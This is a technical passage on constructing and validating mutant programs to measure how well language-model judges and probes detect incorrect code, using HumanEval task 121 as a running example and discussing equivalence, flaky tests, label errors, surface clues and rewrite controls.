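A mutant can be valid in four increasingly demanding senses. It must parse, its names must be defined, its values must have types that fit the operations on them, and the edit should be a mistake that somebody might make. The running example can show a failure at each level. Its reference program goes through each position `idx` and value `x` in `enumerate(lst)` and adds up the values for which `idx%2==0 and x%2==1`.

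| Edit | Result | Requirement that the mutant fails |
|---|---|---|
| erase the word `and` | syntax error | it parses |
| `enumerate(lst)` → `enumerate(x)` | error, because `x` has no value there | names are in scope and assigned |
| `x%2==1` → `lst%2==1` | error, because a list has no remainder | operand types fit |
| `x%2==1` → `idx%2==1` | runs, and returns 0 for every list | it is a plausible mistake |

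Compiling the program enforces the first requirement in any language, and the second in languages such as Java and Go, whose compilers check names. Go's compiler also rejects unused variables and imports, so deleting a statement can make the rest of the program invalid. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) proposes gathering the names from the deleted code into a list so that the program still uses them. This satisfies the compiler, but the list would look strange to a judge.

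Python looks up a name only when it runs the line that contains it. Deleting `total = 0` before a loop that adds to `total` gives a program that compiles but fails when it first enters the loop. Statement deletion was the most common edit on BigCodeBench, so such failures may be common there. A tool can search the syntax tree for names that nothing assigns, but a name that the program assigns on one branch and not on another is harder to catch.

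Variable replacement depends most on knowing which names are available. Deb and colleagues say it is the only operator they know of from the research literature that their text-based method cannot support. A syntax-tree tool can collect the names in scope at each position and choose from those. This would rule out `enumerate(x)`, because `x` does not exist until `enumerate` produces a value for it.

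### Type inference and trivially crashing mutants

For types, Ribeiro and colleagues used astroid, a Python library that builds a syntax tree and tries to work out what each expression will produce. Suppose a program contains these lines:

```
prefix = "item-"
label = prefix + name
```

To find the type of `prefix` in the second line, astroid looks up where the program assigned it and finds a string. Because `+` joins text here, the mutation tool does not replace it with `-`. Ribeiro and colleagues blocked such arithmetic edits on both strings and lists.

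Without the check, the program would stop with a `TypeError` at `prefix - name`, because Python cannot subtract strings. Any test that reached this line would fail and kill the mutant, so the experimenter would keep it and correctly label it "incorrect". But a judge could reject the program on the basis of this type error alone, without reading the specification. Filtering by tests alone can't separate such mutants from those with real logical faults.

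Hamidi, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Round-Trip Mutation Testing*, measured how common crashing mutants are. They reimplemented the operators of MutPy, an older Python tool, and applied them to 40 methods from five open-source projects. None of the mutants had invalid syntax. Of all the mutants, 72% ran properly and were killed by the tests, 10% crashed and were killed, and 18% survived. Crashing mutants therefore made up about 12% of those killed. If a judge rejected every crashing mutant and accepted 20% of the others, its measured false acceptance rate on the killed mutants would be about 17.5% rather than 20%. Hamidi and colleagues also made mutants by having a language model describe a method and then rewrite it from the description. Between 29% and 48% of those crashed, so the distortion would be larger.

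Not every crash is trivial, however. Changing `lst[i]` to `lst[i+1]` in a loop gives a program that works until it reaches the end of the list, and programmers do make this mistake. Zhang and Zhai removed all mutants that throw exceptions under normal execution, to make sure that their postconditions were used. In a test of a judge, the same filter would remove some realistic faults. Blocking edits by type is more selective. An experimenter who can't infer types could get a similar effect by removing only the mutants that stop with a type or name error on every test.

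Type inference often fails in Python because the language does not require programmers to declare types. In `def combine(a, b): return a + b`, nothing shows whether `a` and `b` are numbers or strings. The running example, `def solution(lst)`, has the same problem because nothing in the code shows what the list contains. When inference fails, the tool must either allow the edit or block it. Allowing it brings back mutants that subtract strings, while blocking it removes the arithmetic mutants of many ordinary functions. The choice affects the mix of operators, so experimenters should publish their rule with the mutants.

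PyTation partly avoids this problem by first running the test suite and recording the types that occur. For example, it removes the conversion `int(x)` only if `x` was not already an integer when the tests ran. Running the tests and recording types took about 211 seconds per project on average, compared with less than a tenth of a second for analysing the trees. It also gives no information about code that the tests never reach.

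Recording types may be worth the time. The five PyTation operators that use runtime information had invalid-mutant rates between 3.5% and 15.6%, compared with 55.6% and 66.1% for the two that use only the syntax tree. The lack of type information may not explain the whole gap, because those two operators produced few mutants and make different kinds of edit from the other five (one removes part of a condition and the other removes an element from a list or similar container). Most of PyTation's invalid mutants had correct syntax and failed only when they ran.

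Ribeiro and colleagues also argue that their mutants were sound because their probes separated unseen mutants from reference programs well, which they say would have been impossible if the mutants were malformed. This argument is weak, and the type check is better evidence, because malformed programs can be easy to recognise. If many of the mutants had subtracted one string from another, a probe could have learned to detect type errors and scored well on unseen mutants with the same defect.

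A type check does not test whether an edit is a plausible mistake, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. The condition `idx%2==0 and idx%2==1` uses available names and numbers of the right type, but no position can be both even and odd. Even a check on return values can miss an implausible edit. M5 returns `False` where the task requires a sum. Python treats `False` as an integer equal to 0, so M5 passes a check that only requires an integer, as well as any test whose expected answer is 0.

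## Confirming that a mutant is incorrect

An edit to a correct program doesn't always make it incorrect, so the experimenter has to check each mutant before labelling it. The usual check is to run it on inputs with known answers. The specification of HumanEval task 121, the running example, includes three such inputs, and the table shows what the reference program and the five mutants return for each.

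| Program | [5, 8, 7, 1] | [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] | [30, 13, 24, 321] | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference program | 12 | 9 | 0 | passes all three |
| M1, odd positions | 1 | 6 | 334 | killed by all three |
| M2, "or" for "and" | 13 | 15 | 388 | killed by all three |
| M3, test for odd values dropped | 12 | 9 | 54 | killed by the third only |
| M4, `>=` for `==` | 12 | 9 | 0 | survives |
| M5, returns false | `False` | `False` | `False` | killed by the first two |

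In the first two lists, all the values at even positions are odd, so M3 gives the right answers. The third list has 30 and 24 at even positions, and M3 returns 54 instead of 0.

With only the first two tests, M3 and M4 would both survive. M3 is wrong, and more tests could expose it. M4 is an equivalent mutant that no list of integers could expose, because dividing a Python integer by 2 leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, which makes "at least 1" and "equal to 1" the same condition.

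M5 passes the third test only because the expected answer is 0, which Python treats as equal to `False`. If the comparison also checked the result's type, M5 would fail on all three lists.

### What a failed test proves

A failed test shows that the mutant and the reference program differ on one input. This difference makes the mutant incorrect only if the specification permits that input and the expected answer is right.

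M4 shows why the first condition matters. For the list containing only 3.5, the remainder is 1.5, so the reference program returns 0 and M4 returns 3.5. This difference is irrelevant because the task specifies integer inputs. A tool that generated test inputs without that restriction could still kill M4, and the experimenter would then label a correct program incorrect.

Expected answers can also be wrong. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the report on a family of open code models, describes a task in MBPP, a benchmark of short introductory Python tasks, where one test has the wrong expected value, so every correct program fails it. Running the reference program first will reveal such a test, unless the reference program has the same mistake. In that case, an edit could repair the program, and the repaired version would fail the faulty test.

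The specification may also allow more than one reading. M1 sums the odd values at positions 1, 3, 5 and so on, counting from zero. Someone who counts from one would call those the even positions, and could defend M1 as correct based on the task's one-sentence description. The examples in the HumanEval task rule out this reading, because [5, 8, 7, 1] has to give 12. If an experimenter removes the examples before showing the specification to a judge, M1's label becomes open to dispute.

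### Why equivalence is undecidable

No tool can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. To see why, let $Q$ be any program that takes no input. Suppose a reference program runs $Q$ and then returns 0, and a mutant changes the 0 to 1. If $Q$ eventually stops, the two programs return different values. If $Q$ runs forever, neither program returns anything, and they are equivalent. A tool that always decided equivalence correctly could therefore determine, for any $Q$, whether it stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The difficulty remains even for programs that always stop, because there may be infinitely many inputs to compare.

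Despite this result, proofs about particular pairs are still possible, such as the argument about remainders for M4. A single permitted input on which the mutant and the original program behave differently proves that they are not equivalent, while any number of passed tests may leave the question open. Most practical methods therefore search for such an input, and others try to recognise equivalent mutants from their code.

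### Searching for a difference

Suppose a mutant gives the wrong answer on a fraction $p$ of permitted inputs. The chance that it survives $n$ inputs drawn at random is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A mutant that is wrong on one input in a hundred has a 92% chance of surviving 8 random tests, but only about a 0.2% chance of surviving 640.

*Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) reports that HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per task. People chose these tests deliberately, so they may do better than random ones, but they still miss faults. A manual check in the same study found 19 programs that had passed the tests but were not fully correct, which brought its collection of incorrect programs to 557. One of the 19, written by GPT-3.5, returned an empty string for the number 0 instead of "0", and none of the tests for that task used 0 as an input.

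*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval and 35 times as many as MBPP for the same problems. A language model writes some of the new inputs, and a program makes others by altering existing ones. The EvalPlus developers also call this second step mutation, but it changes the test inputs rather than the program under test.

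Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, measured how much difference the extra tests make for mutants. They ran mutmut's mutants first on the original tests and then on the extended ones. On HumanEval, 4.4% of the mutants passed the original tests and failed at least one of the new ones, and on MBPP the figure was 5.7%. An experimenter who used only the original tests would have had no evidence that these programs were wrong. (The figures are much higher for mutants that language models wrote specifically to pass the original tests.)

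Someone who makes mutants can also produce tests without working out the expected answers, because the reference program supplies them. This method, called differential testing, runs the mutant and the reference program on the same input and compares the results. For M3, a list of four random whole numbers from 1 to 100 reveals the fault whenever position 0 or position 2 holds an even number, which happens three times out of four. Ten such lists would all miss it about once in a million attempts.

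Random inputs are less effective when a fault appears only under unusual conditions. Allamanis and Yin (2025), in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, had a language model read two programs and propose inputs on which they might differ. Their system runs the programs on each input and returns the results to the model, which can then propose new inputs. A second step filters out spurious counterexamples. The system found differences in 18% of the programs that benchmark tests had treated as equivalent to the reference. Those programs were candidate solutions rather than mutants, so the rate for mutants may be quite different. The method still suits mutants well, because an unhelpful input wastes some computing time but doesn't produce a wrong label.

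### Recognising equivalent mutants

Some equivalent mutants follow common patterns. *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging* (2025) gives several examples from Python projects. One changes `len(unknown) == 0` to `len(unknown) <= 0`, which has no effect because a length cannot be negative. Another swaps `continue` for `break` in a block that the program never reaches. A third makes a function split a text into more pieces, but the program uses only the first piece. A tester could kill these mutants by altering Python's own functions, for instance by making `len` return negative numbers, but a specification for an ordinary function doesn't require it to work under such conditions.

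An experimenter can find some equivalent mutants automatically by compiling the reference program and the mutant with optimisation on, then comparing the compiled code. If the code is identical, the programs must behave in the same way, but equivalent programs can also compile to different code. *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017) reports that this comparison identifies about 30% of equivalent mutants. It probably identifies a smaller share in Python, whose standard compiler does little optimisation. M4, for example, compiles to a different comparison instruction from the reference program.

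Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, tested whether language models could do better, using Java and C mutants with known labels. In one of their methods, a classifier learns to recognise equivalent mutants from the vectors that a language model computes for the code. With CodeT5+, a code model from 2023, this gave an average recall of 75.70% and an average precision of 96.02% on Java. These figures are averaged over the equivalent and non-equivalent classes, and they match a detector that finds 128 of the 249 equivalent mutants in the test set and wrongly flags none of the other 1,401. An experimenter could use such a detector to remove about half of the equivalent mutants without removing any non-equivalent ones.

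Results on new programs will probably be worse. All the Java mutants came from 19 programs, and Shu and colleagues divided the mutants at random between training and testing, so the classifier had probably been trained on other mutants of the same programs. They also counted every program that failed to compile as a mistake by the compiler-based method, which makes the language models' lead look larger.

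Asking a language model directly whether a mutant is equivalent has given very uneven results. In the Python study above, a model was prompted to write tests in three ways, each of which also let it flag a mutant as equivalent. It flagged 2,427 of the 7,380 mutants under at least one of the three prompts. Tests that the model had written killed 1,685 of these. The researchers examined 122 of the remaining 742 by hand and found that simple tests could kill 98 of them. They estimated that only about 146 of the 2,427, or 6%, were actually equivalent.

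*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) reports better precision in detecting equivalent mutants. A language model alone found 47% of them. Adding a simple rule-based step before the model raised recall to 96%, with a precision of 95%. Meta's engineers cautioned that these figures were due more to the kind of mutants in their data than to any ability to judge equivalence.

Some newer models do well on short programs. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether pairs of MBPP programs were equivalent after one to five rule-based edits. Accuracy ranged from 55.49% for GPT-4.1-nano to 99.69% for Qwen3-235B. But the equivalent pairs came from edits designed to preserve behaviour, such as renaming a variable. When an edit designed to change behaviour passed all the tests, they discarded the resulting program. The data therefore lacked programs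 like M4, which are the ones an experimenter would need the model to recognise.

Filtering mutants with a language model is also risky when the judge under test is another language model. If both miss the same kinds of fault, the filter will remove as "equivalent" incorrect programs that the judge would have accepted, and the judge's measured false acceptance rate will be too low. This is a reason to use models to propose test inputs, whose results the experimenter can check, and to use their equivalence judgments to choose which surviving mutants to examine more closely.

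### Timeouts and flaky tests

Changing a loop's `i += 1` to `i -= 1`, or deleting it, can make a mutant run forever. Saghatchian and colleagues reject any edit that makes the tests exceed a time limit, and Kiele and colleagues class such mutants as invalid.

Rejecting mutants that time out is safe for the labels, because a timeout doesn't show whether a program is in an endless loop or just slow. For example, removing the early stop from a search that ends at the first match may slow the program without changing its answer. On a busy computer, even an equivalent mutant may exceed a tight limit. However, rejecting these mutants also removes a realistic mistake from the set, since programmers do forget to advance a counter. An experimenter who wants to keep them can set the limit at a generous multiple of the reference program's running time, repeat the run on an idle machine, and confirm by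 reading the code that the loop can't end. It makes sense to report them as a separate category.

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same program. Causes include random numbers, network connections and the order in which parallel tasks finish. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), a study at Facebook, notes that flaky tests undermine the usual assumption that a new failure is due to the mutation. According to *FlakiMe* (2019), which added flakiness in controlled amounts, the chance that such a test wrongly kills a mutant equals the chance that the test flakes. A suite of ten independent tests that each fail 1% of the time will kill an equivalent mutant in about 9.6% of runs.

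To remove flaky tests, the Python study of equivalent mutants ran each test suite 100 times on the unmodified program and dropped every test that failed. This works well for tests that fail often, but a test that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing all 100 runs. Repeating the test that killed the mutant takes less compute and is more reliable. If that test must fail five times in a row for the kill to count, a 1% flake will produce a false kill only once in ten billion attempts, as long as the runs are independent. HumanEval's self-contained functions should rarely need this precaution, but it is more worthwhile for BigCodeBench, whose tasks call external libraries.

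### Two labelling policies

The stricter policy is to keep only killed mutants, as Ribeiro and colleagues did. Each label is then supported by a failed test that anyone can rerun. Zhang and Zhai also kept only mutants that failed the original tests, and Saghatchian and colleagues required at least one test failure from every edit meant to change behaviour.

Discarding survivors is easier for someone testing a judge than for a software tester, who needs them to find gaps in the tests. According to *Comparing Mutation Coverage Against Branch Coverage in an Industrial Setting* (2021), testers commonly remove the equivalent mutants they can recognise and accept the rest as a source of error. An experimenter with thousands of killed mutants can discard all the survivors.

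But the policy favours faults that the tests detect. If the running example had only its first two tests, M3 would be dropped from the set, which could then no longer show whether the judge notices a missing requirement. Suppose that out of 100 mutants, the original tests kill 80 and extended tests kill 5 more. If a judge accepts 3% of the first group and 20% of the second, its false acceptance rate rises from 3% to 4% when the second group is included. Judges may or may not do worse on faults that tests miss, because a fault can affect very few inputs and still be obvious to a reader, such as a special case for the number 17 that the task doesn't call for.

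The experimenter can reduce this bias by improving the tests before making the mutants. Saghatchian and colleagues added one hand-written test to each of eight programs that lacked a test for unusual inputs. Zhang and Zhai selected functions whose tests ran at least 90% of the lines, though they acknowledge that high coverage doesn't guarantee good tests. For instance, the reference program in the running example has a one-line body, so every test runs 100% of it, even the two tests that miss M3.

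The alternative is to label by construction, treating every mutant as incorrect because the operator was meant to introduce a fault. At least one study of contest programs has used this method, which needs no tests and keeps the faults that tests would miss. However, it also mislabels every equivalent mutant as incorrect. Kiele and colleagues cite estimates that 5–20% of mutants are equivalent, and Shu and colleagues cite a range of 4–39%. The proportion varies with the operators and programs, so a figure from one benchmark may not hold for another.

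A sensible compromise is to run the mutants on extended tests, keep the killed ones, and publish the survivors separately without a label, so readers can see how many were excluded. If there are only a few dozen survivors, someone can examine them by hand and move those with real faults into the main set, adding a new test that each one fails.

### What wrong labels do to the score

Even a few equivalent mutants can distort a judge's score. Let $a$ be the judge's true false acceptance rate, $r$ its true false rejection rate, and $e$ the share of the "incorrect" programs that are really correct. The judge accepts a fraction $a$ of the programs that are really incorrect. It accepts a fraction $1-r$ of the mislabelled ones, and the experimenter counts each of these as a missed fault. The measured false acceptance rate is therefore

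$$m = a(1-e) + e(1-r)$$

With $a = 3\%$, $r = 10\%$ and $e = 5\%$, the measured rate is 7.35%, more than double the true rate. In a set of 2,000 programs, the judge would accept 57 of the 1,900 incorrect programs and 90 of the 100 correct ones. All 147 would be counted as missed faults, although the judge would be right about 90 of them.

The distortion also depends on the judge. The formula adds $e(1-r-a)$ to the true rate, so the distortion is largest for judges that make few mistakes. A perfect judge would have a measured false acceptance rate of 5% on this set. Suppose a second judge has a false acceptance rate of 5% and a false rejection rate of 60%. It is worse than the first judge in both respects, but its measured false acceptance rate is 6.75%, lower than the first judge's 7.35%, because it rejects many of the equivalent mutants, as it does correct programs generally.

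An experimenter who knew $e$ could estimate $r$ from the reference programs and solve the formula for $a$, but the result is very sensitive to $e$. If the measured rate is 7.35% and $e$ is between 2% and 8%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5.7%. The correction also assumes that the judge treats equivalent mutants like reference programs, but the judge may be more likely to reject a program with an odd comparison like the one in M4.

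Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, found a distortion of this kind in a real benchmark. The benchmark tests whether language models can review hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each of its 120 pairs originally contained a correct design and one labelled buggy. Language models had written most of the buggy designs, and the labels came from running each design in a simulator. Mahmud examined designs with few simulation mismatches and designs that used explicit delays or special starting values, and found six "buggy" designs that were functionally equivalent to their references.

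In three of the six, the logic was identical to the reference, but a delay in the code made the output arrive too late for the simulated clock. Such delays exist only in simulation and don't affect the manufactured circuit. The other three failed because of how the simulator handled the first moment of a run. One of these had only 2 mismatches in 100 comparisons, both at the start, and all 12 models under test judged it correct.

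Those six pairs made up 5% of the benchmark but accounted for 59 of the 118 missed bugs. The 12 models' combined false acceptance rate was 8.2% with these pairs and 4.3% without them. Using $a = 4.3\%$, $e = 5\%$ and the models' combined false rejection rate of 23.8% on the remaining pairs, the formula gives 7.9%, close to the observed 8.2%.

Because of the six pairs, most models had also wrongly appeared to miss 30–50% of the faults produced by a language model given extra training on hardware code. For nine of the 12 models, all of these apparent misses came from the three designs with delays.

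Programs labelled correct need the same scrutiny. All 12 models disagreed with the label on one design marked correct, and Mahmud traced the disagreement to a specification that didn't match its reference. Unanimous disagreement with a label is therefore a good reason to inspect it. But if the experimenter inspects only the items that judges got "wrong", every correction will improve the judges' scores, while wrong labels that agree with the judges will stay in place. Mahmud avoided much of this bias by using the simulation results and the code to choose which designs to examine. Checking a random sample of the remaining items by hand would also give an estimate of $e$.

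## Removing clues that give the label away

A judge may distinguish mutants from reference programs by a feature of the text unrelated to the fault. For example, if every reference program has comments and no mutant does, a judge can label every program correctly by checking for comments and ignoring the code.

The effect of such a clue depends on the judge. A prompted language model isn't given the labels, so a clue changes its score only if the model already tends to score code with that feature higher or lower. A probe can learn any clue left in its fitting data. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that subtracting one group's average hidden state from the other's keeps every property that systematically separates the two groups.

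Suppose a program's hidden state is $h = cu + fw$, where $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct program and −1 for an incorrect one, and let $f$ be 1 for a program with comments and −1 for one without. Fitting the probe on commented reference programs and uncommented mutants gives $v = 2(u+w)$, so a new program gets the score

$$\frac{c+f}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The probe perfectly separates new pairs of the same kind, but correct programs without comments and incorrect programs with comments both score 0.

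### How far surface features move a prompted judge

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured this for six language models in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 problems from a beginners' contest, with one correct and one incorrect human submission per problem, and removed all comments. They then made six changes that don't affect what a program computes. The table gives the error rates of two of the judges on Python, calculated from the published accuracies.

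| Change to the program | GPT-4o, false rejections | GPT-4o, false acceptances | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, false rejections | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 36.9% | 35.8% | 19.3% |
| Comment "correct code" | 7.8% | 49.0% | 17.2% | 34.7% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 15.4% | 39.2% | 36.8% | 18.7% |
| Comment implying a beginner | 20.4% | 29.0% | 46.8% | 13.2% |
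| Comments that misdescribe the task | 39.5% | 17.5% | 51.3% | 14.5% |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 12.7% | 44.6% | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| An unused function added at the top | 22.3% | 32.8% | 39.3% | 19.8% |

Most of the changes make a judge more likely to accept programs, or more likely to reject them, whether or not they are correct. GPT-4o's average accuracy over the correct and incorrect programs stays between 71% and 76% throughout.

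A feature that correlates with the label can make a judge look better than it is. If the misdescribing comments had appeared only in the incorrect programs, GPT-4o's false rejection rate would have stayed at 15.3%, but its false acceptance rate would have been 17.5% instead of 36.9%. The number of faults it missed would have fallen by more than half, even though it was no better at finding them.

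Length also affects verdicts. Adding eight unused functions to each Python program raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's false acceptance rate from 36.5% to about 53%. Statement deletion always shortens a program, so a judge that favours longer code is more likely to reject those mutants, though a single missing line probably makes little difference.

Moon and colleagues also tested prompting, which proved a poor substitute for removing the clues. When they asked Gemini to write test cases before giving a verdict, the average shift fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points on incorrect programs but only from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones, and accuracy on the unchanged programs dropped from 71.6% to about 66.8%.

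### Layout, comments and names

If a tool prints the mutant from its syntax tree but leaves the reference program as written, the formatting of the two can differ on every line. Python's built-in printer drops comments, puts spaces around operators and usually writes strings in single quotes. For example, `idx%2==0` in the reference program becomes `idx % 2 == 0` in the mutant, even when the edit is somewhere else. If the experimenter prints the reference program the same way, the two texts should differ only by the edit.

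To keep the original layout, an experimenter can instead edit the source text at the position the tool recorded. Both programs then keep their comments, which can reveal the fault. If a comment in the running example reads "odd values at even positions", and mutant M1 selects the odd positions, a judge can find the fault by comparing the line with its comment, without using the specification.

Mutating a line can leave a comment that contradicts the new code. Programmers sometimes leave outdated comments too, but a language model that has misunderstood a task will probably write a comment that agrees with its mistake. The contradiction therefore makes the mutant easier to catch than the error it is meant to represent. Stripping comments from both the original program and the mutant removes this clue. In HumanEval, the docstring contains the task, so the experimenter should give the judge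 that text separately when deleting it from the code.

Names can contradict an edit in the same way. If a mutant drops the test for odd values but still stores its total in `sum_of_odd_elements`, the name reveals the fault. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a renaming tool that could help. It replaces names with placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`, keeps any name defined outside the code it is given, and checks that the syntax tree is otherwise unchanged.

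Renaming the function itself requires care, because the tests call it by name and a mismatch can greatly lower the pass rate. MBPP's task descriptions, for example, leave out the function name that the tests expect. When Fetanat (2026) supplied the names and generated new answers in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, a small Qwen model's estimated chance of passing at least once in 128 attempts rose from 12.45% to 79.38%.

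Neutral names also remove information that a judge would have in practice. Shen and colleagues found that models from 2024 or earlier generally did worse on tasks such as deciding whether a description fits a function as names became less informative. In Moon and colleagues' experiments, even random two-letter names made Gemini more willing to accept programs. It makes sense to apply the same renaming to correct and incorrect programs, and to report results with the original names as well.

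### Code that looks odd

Some operators produce code that people rarely write, such as `if True:` or a function that computes a value and then returns `None`. A judge can reject such programs without knowing the task.

The experimenter can sometimes remove the clue after making the edit. For example, replacing an `if True:` block with its contents leaves the behaviour unchanged, and the program then reads as if its author forgot a check. A `return None` is harder to disguise, so the experimenter should report those mutants separately or leave them out. The experimenter can also put the same oddity into correct programs, for instance by wrapping a line of the reference program in `if True:`, so that the phrase no longer predicts the label. These harmless edits also provide a way to measure false alarms.

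However, judges don't always use a clue that seems obvious. Fetanat studied a judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, that could also see the reference program. It approved 60.56% of one model's answers that failed Python's syntax check, compared with 83.35% of those that passed. Nearly all the invalid answers had a closing bracket that didn't match an opening one, so the programs couldn't run.

Showing the judge the same programs without the specification tests whether the code alone gives the label away. If the judge still rejects far more mutants than reference programs, it can recognise many of the mutants from their code. Some real faults, such as a loop that runs past the end of a list, are also visible without the specification, so the rejection rates for each mutation operator are more informative than the overall rate. The check is less reliable on well-known tasks, because the judge may work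 out the specification from memory.

### Reference programs that the judge remembers

HumanEval dates from 2021 and its solutions are public, so most language models have probably been trained on them. A judge that has memorised a reference program could catch every mutant by treating any difference from that program as a fault, without understanding the code.

Such a judge would also reject correct programs that differ from the reference. M4, the mutant with `>=` in place of `==`, is equivalent to the reference, so it can't serve as an incorrect program, but it can help test for this. If a judge accepts the reference and rejects M4, it may be relying on memory, or it may be rejecting M4 only because the comparison is unusual. Testing the judge on a correct solution written in a different style helps to distinguish the two.

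The usual remedy for memorised solutions is to use recent tasks. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) takes 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection that keeps adding problems from programming contests. The 1,055 problems appeared between May 2023 and April 2025, so a judge trained later may have seen all of them. The experimenter has to compare the task dates with each judge's training cut-off.

Private tasks stay useful for longer, but somebody has to write them and their tests, and using a commercial judge means sending them to the company that runs it. Rewriting a well-known reference program takes less work. The text then no longer matches what the judge may have memorised, although the judge may still recognise the task.

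### Rewriting a program without changing its behaviour

Behaviour-preserving rewrites are the main control because they change several clues at once. A rewrite can change names, layout, the kind of loop and the order of independent steps without changing the program's results. A judge that rejected a mutant because of its fault should also reject the rewritten mutant.

Ribeiro and colleagues used a language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, to rewrite each killed mutant. The model may repair the fault or add another, so they ran the tests again and kept a rewrite only if it had the same "failure fingerprint" as the original mutant. They don't say exactly what the fingerprint records, but a natural choice would be the result of every test.

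M3, the mutant that forgets to check for odd values, shows how this works. Its rewrites might use a loop in place of the one-line sum:

| Program | [5, 8, 7, 1] | [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] | [30, 13, 24, 321] | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 12 | 9 | 54 | |
| Loop over even positions | 12 | 9 | 54 | keep |
| Loop over even positions that checks for odd values | 12 | 9 | 0 | discard, fault repaired |
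| Loop over odd positions | 9 | 6 | 334 | discard, different fault |

After this filter, Ribeiro and colleagues had 9,585 rewrites for 593 BigCodeBench tasks and 1,262 rewrites for 66 HumanEval tasks. They added these to the pairs used to fit and test their probes. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell only slightly, from 83.3% to 81.7% on BigCodeBench and from 71.6% to 71.1% on HumanEval. The rewrites also made little difference to how well the probes transferred to programs written by language models. They concluded that the probes didn't seem to depend on surface features.

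This is fairly good evidence, but the design has one weakness. Only the mutants had rewritten versions, so the rewriting model's style could have given the label away. A probe that used this clue should have scored higher. Scores fell slightly instead, but the two sets of test pairs were different. Rewriting the reference programs with the same model would remove this clue.

### What the fingerprint filter loses

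The filter left about 34 rewrites for every 100 killed mutants on BigCodeBench and 28 on HumanEval. The original mutants came from 1,135 BigCodeBench tasks and 143 HumanEval tasks, and roughly half of the tasks in each benchmark had no rewrites left after filtering.

The losses are unlikely to be random. A language model asked to tidy a program will probably repair the most obvious faults, which are also the ones a judge is most likely to catch. But long programs give the rewriter more chances to change something by accident, so the filter may favour short programs, which are easier to judge. The counts don't show which of these opposing biases is larger. An experimenter can avoid much of the problem by comparing the judge's verdict on each rewrite with its verdict on the mutant that was rewritten, rather than comparing the rewrites with all mutants.

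If the fingerprint includes the text of error messages, renaming a variable can change the message and cause the filter to discard a faithful rewrite. The filter will accept rewrites that fail the same tests for other reasons if the fingerprint records only which tests failed.

Even comparing every output can miss differences between programs when the tests are weak. Suppose a rewrite of M3 adds up only the positive values at even positions. None of the three test lists contains a negative number, so the fingerprints match. But for the list containing only −3, M3 correctly returns −3 and the rewrite returns 0. Running both programs on extra inputs would expose this second fault in the rewrite.

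Rewriting by fixed rules avoids most of this filtering. For example, a tool that consistently renames variables preserves behaviour by design, except in unusual programs that look up names while running. But a rule-based tool can't turn a one-line sum into a loop unless somebody has written a rule for that.

### Faults that models lose after a rewrite

Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *How Accurately Do Large Language Models Understand Code?*, ran a much larger experiment with mutants and rewrites. They took 637 Python and 670 Java programs, each at least 50 lines long and about 250 on average, and injected four kinds of fault: off-by-one errors, misplaced returns, swapped arithmetic operators and swapped logical operators. They gave nine language models the description and the faulty program, told them that the output was wrong, and asked which line was responsible.

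When a model found the right line, the researchers edited the program without changing its behaviour and asked again in a fresh prompt. They added misleading comments, misleading variable names or code that never runs, and in Java they also reordered the functions. They combined several of these changes in some programs. The experiment had 600,010 debugging tasks.

In 78% of the faulty programs, the models could no longer locate a fault they had found before the changes. With a single type of change, they found it again 28.7% of the time with misleading names, 24.55% with misleading comments and 18.5% with unused code. Reordering the Java functions cut accuracy by 83%, although it added no text. Position also mattered in the first round, when half of the faults that the models located were in the first quarter of the program and only 18% were in the last quarter.

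The 78% figure probably overstates the effect of the rewrites. Haroon and colleagues retested only faults that a model had found once, and they don't report retesting the models on the unchanged programs. A model with a 30% chance of finding a fault on any attempt would miss 70% of those faults on a second attempt, even if the code stayed the same. Some of the effect is real, though. In Python, average accuracy fell from 43.0% with one change of a given type to 27.6% with eight, and chance alone wouldn't produce that decline.

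The task also differs from judging. The models were told that a fault existed and had to name its line, so a failure doesn't mean that a judge would accept the program. The comments and names were deliberately misleading, so they were a harsher test than neutral renaming. Haroon and colleagues don't describe running tests to confirm the faults. They treated a fault as valid if at least one model located it, which excludes any fault that all nine models missed.

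All of these models are now old, as are the judges that Moon and colleagues tested. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that such rewrites still affect newer models when they repair real software, which is a different task from judging it. The researchers renamed variables, inserted unused code and rewrote control flow before giving the programs to four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B. The effect varied with the software that ran the model. On one benchmark, Qwen was among the most robust models in one setup and the most fragile in another. An experimenter should therefore run the rewrite check with the same prompt and tools that the judge will have in practice.

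## Measuring a judge on mutants

After confirming the mutants' labels and removing the obvious clues, an experimenter has to choose how to score the judge's answers. The choice matters because a judge can score perfectly on one measure and no better than chance on another.

### Error rates, pairs and score shifts

The basic measures are still the false acceptance rate, taken over incorrect programs, and the false rejection rate, taken over correct ones. Mutants supply the incorrect programs, and the reference programs usually supply the correct ones. Since a mutant and its reference program address the same task, the experimenter can also check the two verdicts together. With one mutant per task,

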